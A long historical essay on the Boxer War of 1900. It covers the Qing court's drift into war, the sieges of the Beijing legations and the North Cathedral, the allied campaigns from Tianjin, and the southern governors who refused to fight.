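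Cixi had reasons to believe the list. Foreigners already ran the Customs, and Britain had helped Kang Youwei escape from her. She told the court that the powers had started the aggression, and asked, "If we must perish, why don't we fight to the death?" Her argument did not depend on winning, because China would gain nothing by giving way if the powers were going to take the army, the revenue and the throne anyway.

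Yet Cixi still did not break off relations. She sent officials to the legations to find out what the foreigners wanted. Conger's despatch of 18 June describes a meeting with two members of the Zongli Yamen, who promised protection but virtually admitted that they could not provide it. The false demands probably convinced Cixi that concessions were useless. The order to the diplomats came two days later, after the court heard about the real ultimatum.

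By then regular troops were already fighting. On 18 June Dong's soldiers joined Boxers in a heavy attack on Seymour's column, which soon gave up its attempt to reach Beijing. The news from Dagu had not yet reached the court, so it is hard to blame the war entirely on that news.

### From the order to leave to the decree

On 19 June the court received a report from Yulu, the governor-general of Zhili, that the admirals had demanded the forts. The court did not know that the forts had already fallen on 17 June. The Zongli Yamen wrote to the diplomats, telling them to leave for Tianjin under Chinese escort by 4 p.m. the next day. The diplomats first learned of the admirals' demand from this letter.

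The diplomats doubted that any escort could get roughly a thousand foreigners safely through country full of Boxers. If they left, they would also abandon the thousands of Chinese Christians who had taken refuge with the missionaries. They replied that 24 hours was too short and asked for a meeting at the Yamen at nine the next morning.

No answer came. On 20 June Ketteler set out for the Yamen in a sedan chair, against his colleagues' advice, with his interpreter and a few Chinese attendants. A Manchu soldier named Enhai shot him dead in the street. The interpreter was wounded but escaped. The other diplomats now would not trust a Chinese escort. The siege began that afternoon when the deadline expired.

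In a joint note printed by the Office of the Historian, the powers later said that regular soldiers had murdered Ketteler "under orders of their chiefs". Enhai also said he had acted on orders, but there is no good evidence that they came from Cixi. Either way, the killing was a disaster for her government. In the *Boxer Protocol (Peking)* (1901), China agreed to send a prince to apologise to the German emperor and to build a memorial arch across the street where Ketteler died. It also sent an envoy to Japan to apologise for Sugiyama's murder.

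On 21 June the court issued the decree usually described as its declaration of war. By then Yulu had reported the fighting at Dagu, but he stressed Chinese successes and left out the loss of the forts. The court opened the decree by accusing foreigners of ingratitude. In the translation in *The Boxer Uprising* (2012), China had "kindly treated" them and let them trade and preach, but they had become steadily less willing to accept Chinese control. The court complained about the demand for the forts but did not mention the four supposed demands about the throne, the revenue and the army. It praised the Boxers and called on the country to fight.

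The decree was an odd declaration of war because it named no enemy country and the court did not formally deliver it to any foreign government. *The Boxer Uprising* dates it two days after the war began, apparently counting the order to the diplomats as the declaration. But Chinese readers had little reason to doubt what the decree meant. The court told its regular troops to fight alongside the Boxers, although several powerful governors ignored the call to war.

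### The officials who died

Cixi later had five senior officials executed. Yuan Chang and Xu Jingcheng died on 28 July, and Xu Yongyi, Lianyuan and Lishan on 11 August, three days before the allies entered Beijing. Conger reported the first two deaths in a telegram of 3 August, published as *Mr. Conger to the Secretary of State* (1900), which describes the men as "progressive" members of the Yamen who had been beheaded. Some accounts mention only the first two, and others put all five deaths on the same day.

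According to a later American despatch published by the Office of the Historian, four of the five were members of the Zongli Yamen. The fifth, Lishan, had headed the Board of Revenue and managed the imperial household. The *Boxer Protocol* says that all five died for protesting against breaches of international law. This explanation suited both the powers and a court that wanted to blame a few bad advisers, but it leaves out that the officials had also made enemies by challenging Duan's faction at the audiences.

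Yuan and Xu were executed more than a month after the June debate, so the executions did not silence it. They came two days after Li Bingheng, the governor whom Germany had forced out of Shandong, arrived in Beijing and urged Cixi to keep fighting. By late July the war was going badly, and officials who had predicted this were a danger to the court.

### A gamble or a misunderstanding?

Many foreigners at the time thought Cixi had chosen the war. *Trouble in China*, a newspaper report from mid-June, quotes The Times as saying she was "insolently staking everything". The Times reached this view when Duan took over the Yamen, before the attack on the Dagu forts. Her actions give the view considerable support. Cixi had promoted supporters of the Boxers, declined to suppress the movement and heard clear warnings about fighting all the powers. She then gave the diplomats a day to leave without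 waiting to see whether the dispute over the forts could be settled.

Xiang (2003), in *The Origins of the Boxer War*, rejects the view that Cixi was chiefly responsible. He argues that the Chinese and foreign governments misunderstood each other, and that she hesitated until the last moment. He sees the declaration of war as little more than an order expelling the diplomats, "designed to bluff and deter". An edict that China's minister in Washington passed on in July gives this account some support. It partly blamed the foreign guards and the fleet at Dagu for the outbreak and promised to protect the legations, although the court had an obvious reason to write this once it was losing.

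The China Quarterly's review, also titled *The Origins of the Boxer War* (2004), calls Xiang's contribution "significant, if not always convincing", which seems fair. Xiang is persuasive about the days before 19 June, when diplomats who feared a massacre called for guards, and the continued arrival of those guards made the court fear an invasion. But the decree of 21 June would have been a poor bluff, because the court did not send it to the governments it was supposed to deter. His description of a bluff fits the order to the diplomats much better.

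Xiang's own account of the court also allows for deliberate choice. He argues that Prince Gong's death in 1898 removed a moderating influence, and that Cixi's coup that year brought incompetent and extremely conservative princes to power. Italy's failure to obtain Sanmen Bay then made them bolder. These princes would have wanted to fight even without a misunderstanding, though they probably needed one to persuade Cixi.

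Cixi seems to have drifted towards war until 17 June and then chosen it over the next few days, relying on bad information. As late as 19 June, she could still have protested about the forts, kept the diplomats in Beijing and put Ronglu's best troops between them and the Boxers. This might have turned the Boxers against the dynasty, and her soldiers were already fighting Seymour's men. But she would have had one armed movement to deal with, rather than a war against eight powers with that movement as her ally.

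## The sieges in Beijing and the allied march from the coast

China won the first campaign of the war. On 10 June the British admiral Edward Seymour left Tianjin to reinforce the legations in Beijing, about 80 miles away by rail. He put roughly 2,000 sailors and marines on five trains and expected a short journey. Nie Shicheng's troops were camped beside the line, but they let him through because conflicting orders from Beijing had confused them.

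### Seymour at Langfang

The plan depended entirely on the railway, but Boxers had torn up the track ahead of the trains, so Seymour's men kept stopping to lay new rails. A correspondent quoted in MIT Visualizing Cultures' *War & Siege* complained that the rebels pulled up rails faster than the troops could replace them. Boxers then wrecked the line behind the trains, which cut Seymour off from his supplies. The main force got no further than Langfang, roughly halfway to Beijing.

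At first the attackers were Boxers with swords and spears, and rifle fire killed many of them. On 18 June regular soldiers joined the attack on the trains at Langfang. Some served under Dong Fuxiang, whose troops were mostly Muslims from Gansu, in the northwest, and carried modern rifles. In The Graphic, a British weekly, a naval officer who had been with the column put the Chinese troops at 4,000 to 5,000, while another correspondent wrote of 16,000 to 20,000. The officer's figure is easier to believe, since the allies had only about 900 troops there and held their ground.

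Seymour turned back. He abandoned the trains when he reached a ruined bridge, put the wounded on junks and marched along the river, with Boxer prisoners towing some of the boats. On 22 June, a few miles short of Tianjin, his men captured the Xigu arsenal and found rice, medical supplies, field guns and a great deal of ammunition. Chinese troops kept them surrounded there until about 2,000 men came from Tianjin and brought them back on 26 June. The usual count is 62 killed and 228 wounded, about one man in seven.

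Seymour had no secure base, no cavalry to scout for him and no transport apart from the trains. The Boxers had already stopped his expedition by pulling up the rails when Dong's riflemen defeated it.

### The battle for Tianjin

While Seymour was away, the Chinese attacked the foreign settlements at Tianjin. These stood along the river, a mile or two southeast of the walled Chinese city, and held about 700 foreign civilians and 2,400 troops. Chinese artillery opened fire on 17 June, the day the allies took the Dagu forts. An estimated 15,000 regular soldiers surrounded the settlements, along with a shrinking number of Boxers. A force of 400 Russians and 131 American marines tried to break through from the coast but ran into an ambush two miles from the city. About 5,000 reinforcements got through on 23 June and reopened the route to the sea.

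The Chinese gunners hid their guns carefully and fired so accurately that some foreigners believed a rumour that the Chinese had kidnapped Russian instructors and were forcing them to aim. By one estimate, the gunners fired 60,000 shells into the settlements, but most failed to explode because inefficient and corrupt arsenals had made them badly.

The court had rebuked Nie, the ablest of the Chinese commanders there, for fighting the Boxers and then ordered him to fight beside them. The Boxers hated him, and some shot at his men. In early July the court stripped him of his rank for failing to take the settlements but left him in command. He died under fire on 9 July, and some accounts suggest that he deliberately exposed himself to it.

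The allies attacked the walled city on 13 July with about 6,900 men. British, American, Japanese and French troops headed for the south gate and had to cross more than a mile of flat, swampy ground. About 12,000 Chinese soldiers held the city and the nearby forts, and their fire pinned the attackers in the mud until dark. The Americans' dark blue shirts made them easy targets, and Emerson Liscum, who commanded their Ninth Infantry, died picking up the regiment's flag. Nobody had overall command of the allied force, and the contingents got in one another's way.

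Japanese engineers tried repeatedly to blow up the south gate, but the defenders kept cutting or putting out the fuses. At about 3 a.m. a Japanese soldier lit a very short fuse by hand and died in the explosion, which broke the gate open. The Russians got through the east gate, and the Chinese withdrew. Fukushima Yasumasa, the Japanese general, had advised leaving them a way out because he expected trapped troops to fight to the death. Allied soldiers then looted the city, raped women and killed civilians.

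The allies lost about 250 killed and 500 wounded, more than in any other battle of the war. The Japanese had 320 casualties, the Russians and Germans together 140, the Americans 123, the British 104 and the French 63. Nobody has a reliable figure for the Chinese dead.

### The siege of the legations

The legation quarter in Beijing measured about three-quarters of a mile by half a mile. A census during the siege counted 473 foreign civilians, 79 of them children. There were also 409 guards and about 2,800 Chinese Christians who had taken refuge there. Most of the civilians crowded into the British legation. Claude MacDonald, the British minister, took command of the defence, but the other countries' guards treated his orders as optional.

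The guards had three machine guns and a small Italian cannon. The besieged also found an old muzzle-loading barrel inside the lines, mounted it and used it to fire Russian shells that had been hidden in a well. They called the gun "the International". Missionaries organised the food, sanitation and fortifications, and Chinese Christians did most of the digging and carrying, often under compulsion.

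For the first few days neither side had much of a plan. The attackers set fire to buildings next to the British legation, and on 23 June the flames destroyed most of the Hanlin Academy and many irreplaceable Chinese books. Each side blamed the other. Chinese troops then began pushing barricades forward, a few feet at a time, until in places the two lines were 50 feet apart.

The city wall, about 45 feet high and 40 feet wide, ran along the south side of the quarter, and anyone who held that stretch could fire down into the legations. The Chinese drove the Germans off it on 30 June, leaving the American marines alone there with a Chinese barricade almost touching their own. At 2 a.m. on 3 July, 56 British, Russian and American troops rushed the barricade, found many of its defenders asleep and killed about 20 of them. The Chinese did not seriously threaten the wall again.

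The besiegers came closer to winning on 13 July, the same day as the assault on Tianjin. Their engineers had tunnelled under the French legation, and a mine destroyed most of it. Across a canal from the British legation, the Japanese officer Shiba Goro had been defending the mansion where most of the Chinese Christians were living. Heavy attacks pushed his men back to their last line.

A conciliatory message arrived from the Chinese government the next day, and on 17 July most of the firing stopped. News of the defeat at Tianjin reached senior officials around 16 July, so it probably strengthened the case for a truce but did not prompt the first message. Some Chinese soldiers walked over to Shiba's position, tried to make friends and offered protection. He declined, and they sent in fruit. The court sent food too, though the besieged were suspicious of it. An earlier truce, on 25 June, had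 lasted only a few hours.

The truce held unevenly until the night of 13 August, when the Chinese began a heavy bombardment with the relief force nearly at the gates. By the end of the siege, 55 of the 409 guards had died and 135 had been wounded, and thirteen foreign civilians had also died. The foreigners ate horsemeat and musty rice, while many Chinese Christians, especially the Catholics, were starving. The American general Adna Chaffee found that some had been killing dogs to eat.

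Klingenberg (2023), in *Americans and the Dragon*, praises the skill of the American defence and notes that the marines saved 1,500 of their original 10,000 rounds. But they badly needed the truce, because several more weeks like the first four would probably have used up the rest.

### The North Cathedral

A second group held out about three miles away in the Catholic North Cathedral, known as the Beitang, with far less help. MIT Visualizing Cultures counts 71 priests, nuns and soldiers and 3,400 Chinese Christians there, though other figures differ slightly. Only about 40 French and Italian sailors defended the cathedral. Paul Henry, the young French officer in command, died on 30 July.

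The cathedral was a Catholic stronghold in the middle of the capital, and Prince Duan's supporters particularly wanted to destroy it. Boxers attacked it alongside Manchu troops from Duan's corps. Qixiu, a senior official, sent for a monk from the holy mountain of Wutai who supposedly had stronger magic than the Boxers. According to an official's memoir, the monk announced that Guandi, the god of war, had possessed him. He rode at the cathedral on a red horse, carrying a great blade and a Confucian classic, but gunfire killed him and the horse returned without him.

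The attackers did more damage with mines, one of which killed dozens of people on 12 August. The July truce did not cover the cathedral, so fighting there continued, and the court sent its defenders no melons. The defenders buried more than 400 people, most of whom had died of hunger or disease. Allied troops reached the cathedral on 16 August, two days after they relieved the legations.

About 40 sailors held the large cathedral compound for eight weeks against Boxers and regular soldiers. Ronglu's caution may explain why the legations survived, but it explains the cathedral's survival less well, because Duan's men were trying hard to take it. Those men had little training in assaulting a defended position, and the Boxers who charged the compound had no protection against rifles.

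### Did Ronglu hold back his guns?

Arthur Smith, an American missionary who lived through the legation siege, thought the Chinese could have ended it in an hour if they had been willing to lose a few hundred men. An American officer said he could find no military reason for their failure. Both men may have underrated how hard it was to take barricades and walls in a crowded city, but the Chinese certainly had the means to do more. Ronglu, who had overall command in Beijing, controlled modern German artillery and used very little of it.

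The Graphic put the number of shells fired at the legations at 3,000, most of them too high. The estimate for Tianjin was 60,000 in about four weeks. Both figures are rough, but even if the gunners in Beijing fired all 3,000 in the four weeks before the July truce, those at Tianjin fired about twenty times as many in the same length of time. Bad ammunition explains why shells failed to explode, but not why the gunners in Beijing fired so few.

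One explanation comes from a story later told in China. Zhang Huaizhi, an artillery officer, had orders to shell the legations and asked Ronglu to confirm them in writing. Ronglu refused, but said that people in the palace would hear the guns anyway. Zhang understood him to mean that the noise would be enough, and spent the night firing over the legations at empty ground. The story is suspiciously neat, but it fits what the besieged reported about the shells.

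Ronglu later claimed that he had managed to "avert the crowning misfortune" of the ministers' deaths. He had a motive to claim this, because the powers were drawing up lists of officials to punish. The Jingshan diary supports him with vivid scenes in which he refuses to let Dong have heavy guns, but it is a forgery, so historians who think Ronglu saved the legations need other evidence. The Dutch scholar J. J. L. Duyvendak defended the diary in 1924 but changed his mind in 1940, according to *Sir Edmund Backhouse, 2nd Baronet*. In 1991 Lo Hui-min set out to prove beyond doubt that it was forged.

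Other evidence counts against Ronglu. In a letter attributed to Dong, written after the court dismissed him, Dong complains that Ronglu told him in person to besiege the legations and said he could use artillery. Dong was bitter and wanted to share the blame, so the letter is no more impartial than Ronglu's claim. But troops under Ronglu's authority pressed the attack on the French legation, and on 13 July they used a mine and nearly broke the defence. A commander who only wanted to make noise is unlikely to have allowed this.

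Ronglu probably withheld most of his heavy guns while letting the infantry fight in earnest. The pattern of shelling supports this and does not depend on anyone's later excuses. But he could not have done it without Cixi's tacit consent. The palace was close enough for her to hear how little artillery he was using, and she left him in command for eight weeks.

Cixi's own conduct was just as mixed. She sent food to the legations her soldiers had been attacking, and her officials passed on foreign governments' enquiries about the people inside. The diplomats were useful to her as hostages, and killing them would have made any settlement much harder. But stopping the siege would have meant confronting Duan, Dong and thousands of armed Boxers inside the capital. Li Bingheng's arrival in late July strengthened the war party. Cixi seems to have been keeping both war and a settlement open, and her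 army could not win the siege while she did so.

### The August march

The allies took three weeks to leave Tianjin. Before Seymour's defeat, many of them had assumed that a small foreign force could easily defeat Chinese troops. After the hard fighting in June and July, some commanders wanted 50,000 or even 70,000 men before they moved. The British and American generals threatened to go without the others, who then agreed to start on 4 August.

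The allies hurried because they feared for the legations. Newspapers had reported a massacre there, and on 21 July The Illustrated London News printed portraits of the "probable victims". They were still alive, and a truce was in effect. By then Conger had got a coded telegram through to Washington, but some people doubted it was genuine.

Histories often give the relief force as 20,000 men. The national figures add up to somewhat less:

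| Country | Assault on Tianjin, 13 July | March on Beijing, 4 August |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Russia | 2,500 | 4,300–4,500 |
| Britain | 800 | 3,000 |
| United States | 900 | 2,500 |
| France | 600 | 800 |
| Germany and Austria-Hungary | 100 | Small parties, not counted |
| Total | 6,900 | 18,600–18,800 |

Most of the soldiers in the British contingent were Indian. The eight powers had agreed on a German commander-in-chief, Alfred von Waldersee, but he was still in Europe. The generals in China settled their plans in councils of war, and each kept control of his own men.

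This time the allies marched beside the river instead of relying on the railway, and junks carried most of their supplies. The Boxers had no way to close the river comparable to tearing up rails. According to Klingenberg, each American infantryman carried one day's rations, the wagons held four days' more, and another ten days' worth went by water. Chinese labourers poled the boats. Troops left along the route guarded the line back to Tianjin.

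The main Chinese line was at Beicang, where 10,000 to 12,000 soldiers had dug in. The Japanese led the attack on 5 August and won by noon, losing 60 killed and 240 wounded. The next day British, American and Russian troops took Yangcun. Seven Americans were killed and 59 wounded, and Klingenberg thinks, from the medical evidence, that allied shells probably caused more of these casualties than Chinese shells did. Yulu, the governor-general who had sent the court misleading reports from Dagu, killed himself after the defeat.

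After Yangcun the heat gave the allies more trouble than the Chinese army did. The road ran between fields of corn 10 to 15 feet high, which shut out the breeze. Japanese and Russian troops at the front drained many of the wells before the Americans reached them, and hundreds of men collapsed. Li Bingheng had taken command of part of the defence, but his troops scattered. He reported seeing tens of thousands of soldiers filling the roads and fleeing before they had met the enemy, and then he too killed himself.

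Allied soldiers murdered many civilians along the way. Klingenberg quotes Americans who saw severed heads on stakes, bodies in the river and women drowning themselves to escape Russian troops. A staff officer watched a Russian kick a boy of about seven in the face for sport. These witnesses mostly blamed the Russians and Japanese, who marched ahead of them, and insisted that their own army punished such crimes. The American army did sentence one American to 20 years in prison for attacking a woman. But soldiers are not the best judges of their own side's conduct, and the killing was too widespread to blame on a few brutal individuals.

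The generals had planned to spend 13 August scouting the approaches to Beijing and then attack together, but the Russians attacked one of the eastern gates that night. By morning the other contingents were hurrying towards the city. The Russians and Japanese met stiff resistance, and the French got lost. American infantrymen climbed the wall by hand. The British found a gate almost undefended, crossed the southern part of the city and sent Indian soldiers up a drainage channel under the inner wall. They reached the legations at about three in the afternoon. On 15 August American artillery blasted through several gates on the way to the palace, but Cixi was already fleeing west.

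### How large was the military gap?

Many foreigners concluded that China had lost because its army was backward. *Some Did It for Civilisation; Some Did It for Their Country* (Elliott, 2002) challenges this view by separating eyewitnesses from "image makers", the artists and editors who shaped public opinion without seeing the war. Chinese image makers were no more reliable than foreign ones. One popular print shows Nie's army fighting the allies on 24 July, ten days after Tianjin fell and two weeks after Nie died.

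Elliott bases her case partly on American photographs. Frog in Well's *Chinese youth defending their rights* (2013), a history teacher's discussion of her book, reproduces one of Chinese infantry firing from behind a bank at Tianjin and comments that the soldiers could almost be American marines. Elliott argues that Americans had a more developed tradition of war photography than other nations and were less inclined than the British to see the Chinese as comic-opera figures. The China Quarterly's review, *Some Did It for Civilization, Some Did It for Their country* (2003), calls her thesis "strongly revisionist" and the book "labyrinthine".

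A photograph can show a soldier's rifle and uniform, but it shows little about his training, and the photographer may have posed it. The fighting at Tianjin is better evidence for Elliott's view. Chinese troops there used the ground well, aimed their guns accurately and held off a determined assault for most of a day. The allied generals, who had no reason to flatter them, then asked for 50,000 men. However, an American who surveyed the battlefield thought that a really formidable enemy in the Chinese position would have wiped out the attackers.

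Technology explains what happened to the Boxers, who died in their thousands "in front of foreign-made guns", as Robert Bickers writes in his introduction to the collection by Bickers and Tiedemann. But the Qing army had foreign-made guns too, including Mauser rifles and Krupp artillery, and some of its units were as well armed as the troops they faced. Klingenberg notes, however, that Chinese soldiers used 14 types of rifle, from modern repeaters to old muzzle-loaders, and had little competent instruction in how to use them. The variety also made it hard to supply each soldier with the right cartridges. Klingenberg also cites Edward Parker, who wrote about China at the time and thought that most of the units available to defend Beijing had modern magazine rifles. The description of mixed rifles and poor instruction rests largely on a tour of garrisons across the country in 1898, so it probably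 fits the provinces better than the force around the capital.

The allies had a clearer advantage in ammunition, supply and coordination. Their shells usually exploded, and their ships could bring more men and ammunition without interference from the Chinese navy. American observers particularly admired the Japanese, whose staff officers could coordinate infantry, cavalry and artillery. China had bought weapons without building enough of the factories, schools and staffs its army needed to use them.

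Even so, the Chinese should have outnumbered the allies. A contemporary estimate, also cited by Klingenberg, gave the court some 130,000 men to defend the capital region, but estimates for the main battles put only 10,000 to 15,000 Chinese regulars in the field. At Beicang, a few days' march from Beijing, the Chinese were probably outnumbered.

The best troops belonged to the Guards Army, which Ronglu had organised after 1898 in five divisions that never fought together. Nie's division exhausted itself at Tianjin fighting the Boxers as well as the allies. Song Qing's men fought there and then at Beicang. Dong's were mostly occupied around the legations, and Ronglu kept his own in Beijing. Yuan Shikai had perhaps the best-trained division, about 19,000 men by then, and kept almost all of it in Shandong. Several southern governors also refused to send their armies.

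The allied generals all wanted to reach the legations, although they also had no single commander, shelled their own men at Yangcun and broke their own plan at Beijing. The Chinese commanders disagreed about whether to fight at all, and the court rebuked Nie for attacking Boxers while tolerating Ronglu's reluctance to attack foreigners. This division probably contributed more to China's defeat in the campaign between June and August than any shortage of modern weapons.

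It is much less likely that a united command could have won the war. More troops on the road from Tianjin might have stopped the 18,800 tired allied soldiers in the August heat, and Seymour's retreat showed that an allied column could fail. But the powers controlled the sea, and Germany alone was already sending about 20,000 more soldiers. China had no arsenals that could keep up with the powers, and a massacre in the legations during the delay would have left the court far less to bargain with.

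## The southern and eastern governors who refused to fight

Most of China's provinces stayed out of the war. On 21 June the court called on the country to fight, but the officials who governed the Yangzi valley and the south ignored the order. They promised to protect foreigners and asked the powers to keep their troops away in return.

Three governors-general, whom foreigners called viceroys, led the refusal. Liu Kunyi governed Jiangsu, Jiangxi and Anhui from Nanjing. Zhang Zhidong governed Hubei and Hunan from Wuchang, across the Yangzi from the treaty port of Hankou. Li Hongzhang, who had negotiated the peace with Japan in 1895, governed Guangdong and Guangxi from Canton. Yuan Shikai cooperated with them from Shandong. Sheng Xuanhuai, who ran the imperial railways and telegraphs from Shanghai, passed messages among them and devised much of their plan.

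### Fear of the foreign navies

The governors thought the Boxers would give the powers an excuse to occupy the Yangzi. *The Making of the Circular Notes* (Madson, 1966) reports that in mid-June about 150 Russian soldiers approached Hankou on a tea ship and withdrew under British pressure. The British consul at Hankou then offered to send warships upriver. Zhang declined, saying that he and Liu could keep order themselves.

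Pelham Warren, Britain's acting consul-general in Shanghai, also suggested that Liu ask for British protection. Sheng told Liu this was a trick. Liu ordered his forts to resist if the British tried to seize them, and sent a thousand extra soldiers to Wusong and Jiangyin, which guarded the lower Yangzi. He was willing to fight Britain over the river, but he thought a war against all the powers was hopeless.

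Liu and Zhang turned to the United States, whose admiral had refused to attack the Dagu forts. On 20 June they telegraphed Ronglu to propose that China ask the Americans to arrange a truce. Li Bingheng, who later joined the war party, also signed the telegram. China's minister in Washington, Wu Tingfang, passed on the governors' offer to protect foreigners. President McKinley promised not to send forces into Liu's and Zhang's provinces while the two governors kept order, and Wu thanked him on 23 June (Wu, 1900, *Mr. Wu Ting-fang to Mr. Hay*).

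### The "forged" decree

Also on 23 June, Li, Liu, Zhang, Yuan and two other governors sent a joint telegram to the powers, which the Office of the Historian publishes in translation. They said they had received no war decree, and took this as evidence that the court did not want to break off relations. The decree may not have reached them, because it was only two days old and communications with Beijing were poor.

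The governors soon needed a different excuse. On 24 June Sheng telegraphed that they should act together to protect their territory, and that this would not violate an edict of 20 June. Xinmin Weekly (2021) prints his message and Li's reply, in which Li said that the decree of 21 June was forged and that Guangdong would not obey it. By this account, Li was not defying the throne. The governors similarly told foreigners that Prince Duan had usurped the court's authority and that the Boxers were rebels.

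They probably did not believe this. When the court ordered them to send troops north, Liu, Zhang and Yuan replied with respectful excuses, which they would hardly have owed a usurper. Li told a journalist in Canton that he would do nothing aggressive "unless ordered". The governors also hid the decree. Madson, citing the American consul at Hankou, says they posted it only in the Chinese quarters of a few villages, where foreigners were unlikely to notice it.

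### The bargain in Shanghai

Shanghai was close to panic. John Goodnow, the American consul-general, reported that trade had stopped, cotton mills had closed and thousands of Chinese were leaving the city. People were withdrawing silver from the banks and refusing paper money. Eight foreign warships lay in the harbour, and many residents expected them to attack.

A scholar who wrote under the name Xi Yin later said he had suggested a formal agreement. Sheng objected that he had no authority to negotiate with foreign countries. Xi Yin proposed that the governors send representatives to Shanghai's chief local official, the *taotai*, who could then deal with the consuls. The Chinese representatives and the consuls met on 26 June. Sheng did most of the talking for the Chinese. When Goodnow asked about the court's order to attack foreigners, Sheng lied and said the court approved of the governors'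 policy.

The Chinese side had drafted nine articles. The powers would protect the foreign settlements in Shanghai, and Liu and Zhang would protect foreigners and their property in the rest of the Yangzi region. Foreign warships would stay away from the river forts and the Shanghai arsenal. If a power sent extra ships without the governors' consent and this provoked a riot, China would not pay for the damage.

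The consuls did not sign these articles but sent the taotai a letter, which Goodnow (1900) copied to Washington in *Mr. Goodnow to Mr. Cridler*. In it they welcomed the governors' promise to keep the peace and pay for any damage by rioters. In return, they said their governments had no intention, individually or collectively, of taking hostile action or landing "any hostile force" in the Yangzi valley as long as the governors could and did uphold foreigners' treaty rights.

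The letter was worse for the governors than their draft. Madson finds that Liu and Zhang had wanted to avoid sole responsibility for damage because it would weaken their position in a later settlement. But the consuls recorded them as accepting it. The letter also set no limit on the number of warships that could enter the river, and each power could decide for itself whether the governors were keeping order.

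Washington did not authorise its consuls to consult the governors until 27 June. Goodnow replied in *Mr. Goodnow to Mr. Hay* that they had already had to do so. Wu then submitted the nine articles to the American government, which declined to ratify them. The Morning Oregonian's *Kempff's Bad News* (1900) explains that the Cabinet would not excuse China in advance for attacks on foreigners. The Cabinet instead gave a conditional promise of peace, partly because it would then need fewer ships in the south.

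Britain was even less willing to limit its freedom to act. On 2 July a member of Parliament asked whether the consuls had signed a declaration of non-interference. Hansard (1900), the record of parliamentary debates, shows that the government avoided the question and said that its senior naval officer at Wusong had "full discretion to act". Hansard also shows that on 19 July the government promised the governors the "full support" of British ships in restoring order. Britain already had gunboats at other Yangzi ports and more warships waiting at Wusong. British merchants wanted an explicit promise to protect the governors' lives and offices if the court turned on them, but the government replied that it had given every assurance requested.

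In August Britain landed Indian troops in Shanghai, and France, Germany and Japan followed. The Chinese draft had left the settlements to the powers, so this was not clearly a breach, but Liu had hoped to avoid it. The powers' suspicion of one another probably restrained them more than the bargain did. Liu and Zhang had counted on this suspicion, and on 26 June they explained to the throne that the other powers feared Britain, and that Britain was holding back so as not to encourage them.

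### Sheng's businesses and Zhang's loan

Sheng had private reasons to want peace. Besides holding official posts, he controlled the China Merchants' Steam Navigation Company, whose ships enemy navies could easily have captured. Zheng Guanying, a merchant who worked with him, arranged for the ships to fly foreign flags. Dai (2014), in *再论“东南互保”时期的郑观应*, a study of Zheng during these months, says that he did not want to suffer a real disaster for the sake of an empty reputation. Sheng's political argument may still have been sincere, since a war on the Yangzi would have ruined many people besides him.

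Keeping the peace was expensive, and Zhang soon ran short of money to pay his soldiers. On 28 August he borrowed £75,000, about half a million taels, from the Hongkong and Shanghai Bank with a British government guarantee. The agreement, held by the Public Record Office, set interest at 4 per cent over ten years and gave the bank a second claim on the salt likin at Yichang, a port further up the Yangzi. The British consul-general at Hankou controlled the release of the money and could demand evidence of how Zhang spent it. If Zhang missed a payment, Britain could require him to put further revenues under the Imperial Maritime Customs.

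The loan was small, but its conditions resembled those under which the court had lost control of much of its customs revenue. Zhang kept foreign troops out of his provinces partly by letting a foreign consul supervise part of his army's pay. He expected to need another 500,000 taels within three months, and Belgian and German officials had already offered to lend it.

### Yuan Shikai in Shandong

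Yuan's position was more dangerous than the others'. His province bordered Zhili, it still contained many Boxers, and the consuls' letter did not cover it. Germany might have used another attack on its citizens as a reason to advance inland from Jiaozhou.

When the court ordered Yuan to send 3,000 men, he sounded obedient but kept his army. In a memorial of 28 June, he answered that he had only 7,000 men, too few to defend Shandong, and that marching back and forth had exhausted them. That figure was less than half the usual estimate of his strength, probably because he left out the provincial troops he was retraining.

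Yuan continued to suppress the Boxers, though he could not protect every mission. On 25 June attackers destroyed the American Presbyterian buildings at Weixian, but the missionaries escaped. A few days later a steamer brought 73 missionaries from Shandong and Henan to the port of Yantai. Yuan also relayed telegrams between Beijing and the south, so both the court and the southern governors needed him.

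### Zhili, Shandong and the Yangzi compared

| | Zhili | Shandong | Yangzi provinces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local policy | Officials tolerated the Boxers, then fought the powers | Yuan suppressed the Boxers | Liu and Zhang kept order |
| Violence in 1900 | Mass killing of converts, major battles and allied reprisals | 290 converts killed | No battles with the powers, but some killings |
| Foreign troops | Occupied Beijing, Tianjin and much of the province | Mainly in and near the German and British leases | Mainly in Shanghai |
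| Local authority | Yulu killed himself, and foreign officers governed the main cities | Yuan stayed in office | Liu and Zhang stayed in office |

The Yangzi provinces clearly did better, although they were not entirely peaceful. In July attackers at Hengzhou in Hunan, one of Zhang's provinces, killed an Italian bishop and two priests. Another eleven missionaries and children died at Quzhou in Zhejiang, a neighbouring province whose governor had at first circulated the court's orders. The powers did not use these deaths as grounds to abandon their promises, which suggests that they had little wish for a second war.

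The governors' decision explains only part of the difference between the Yangzi valley and the north. The Boxers had no real base in the valley, and the drought that had filled their ranks was in the north. The besieged diplomats were in Beijing, so a relief force had to cross Zhili whatever its officials did. Britain had more trade to lose on the Yangzi than anywhere else in China, and no power could seize the region without alarming the others. Liu and Zhang also had troops who obeyed them, while Yulu had to deal with thousands of Boxers, quarrelling generals and a court that kept changing its orders.

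Shandong is a better match for Zhili because it had the same drought and the Boxers began there. Yuan's success there is good evidence that a determined governor could have prevented much of the violence. But he had one of China's best armies, and he had driven some of the province's Boxers into Zhili.

Because the south was quiet, the powers could send more of their troops to Tianjin and Beijing, while the southern governors kept their best soldiers at home. According to a report from Shanghai, Zhang sent 3,000 untrained men towards Beijing and held back those with foreign training. Zhili therefore suffered partly because the south stayed out of the war, so its losses cannot simply be compared with the south's safety as if the two were independent.

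### Traitors, loyalists or early warlords?

According to Xinmin Weekly, many people at court regarded Li as a traitor and wanted him dead. Madson cites later Communist historians who accused the governors of siding with the foreigners. But Chiculture, a Hong Kong educational site, calls the governors "more insightful and more sensible" than Cixi's faction, and Madson thinks they acted out of real concern for China.

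The charge of disloyalty is strong in one respect, since the governors disobeyed a wartime order, withheld troops and lied about what the court wanted. Some accounts say they discussed making Li Hongzhang president of a republic if the dynasty fell, though the evidence for this is thin.

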